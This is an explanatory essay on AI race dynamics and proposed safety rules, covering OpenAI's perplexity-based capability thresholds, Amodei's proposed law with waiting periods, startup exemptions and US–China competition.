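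On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to AI capability and pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defends competition as a way to give people choice and prevent the concentration of power, so the plan would limit the race without ending it. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

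$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. If the model always gives that token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If the probability is always one in eight, the perplexity is 8.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity, the measure the plan would limit, is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The limit would therefore favour developers that improve their models in ways perplexity doesn't capture. The plan also names nobody to verify compliance and no penalty for breaking the agreement.

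Amodei prefers a law with mandatory risk assessments and tests, embedded evaluators, and regulators who can block the training or release of a model that lacks adequate safeguards. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period, with an exemption for safety research.

The waiting period would weaken the feedback loop that could let a leader pull far ahead. At the recent pace of 16 points a year on Epoch's index, a developer that waited 60 to 90 days would do its research with models 2.6 to 3.9 points behind its best. If each point raises research productivity by 9 percent, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, the wait would make its researchers 20 to 29 percent less productive. Anthropic's 14-day wait would make researchers about 5 percent less productive. The true effects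 are probably smaller, because 9 percent is likely too high. The rule would hardly change competition for customers, because it restricts how a developer uses a model in its own research, not whether it can sell the model. But a developer might release several slightly better models so that none counts as "much more capable".

A binding law would stop the companies it covers from gaining an advantage by skipping the safety measures it requires. In Han and colleagues' race model, such rules help when competition favours unsafe development even though developers would all earn more if all of them were safe. Developers would still compete to comply as cheaply as possible, which may not be safe. thezvi thinks any large developer could produce a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much. He says Anthropic already writes one safety framework for California's AI safety law and another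 that it takes more seriously. Like Amodei, he wants developers to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they comply. Liability would give them a reason to prevent accidents that lawmakers didn't foresee.

Safety laws could also protect large companies from new competitors. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04 percent for one that earns $50 billion. California's law and New York's RAISE Act try to avoid this by tying their requirements to annual revenue of at least $500 million. Lawfare reports that startups dispute that these exemptions spare them the extra work. If the startups are right, the laws would make the market more of an oligopoly. By Millidge's reasoning, that would help the remaining companies afford safety, but customers would pay more and have fewer developers to choose from.

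American law also can't bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over them at six to 12 months at most, which he considers enough to allow reasonable precautions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train some of their models on the output of American models and could steal American methods, so a slowdown would leave them less to copy. This would probably reduce the risk that they take the lead, but they could still close the gap until it was too small for most customers to notice.
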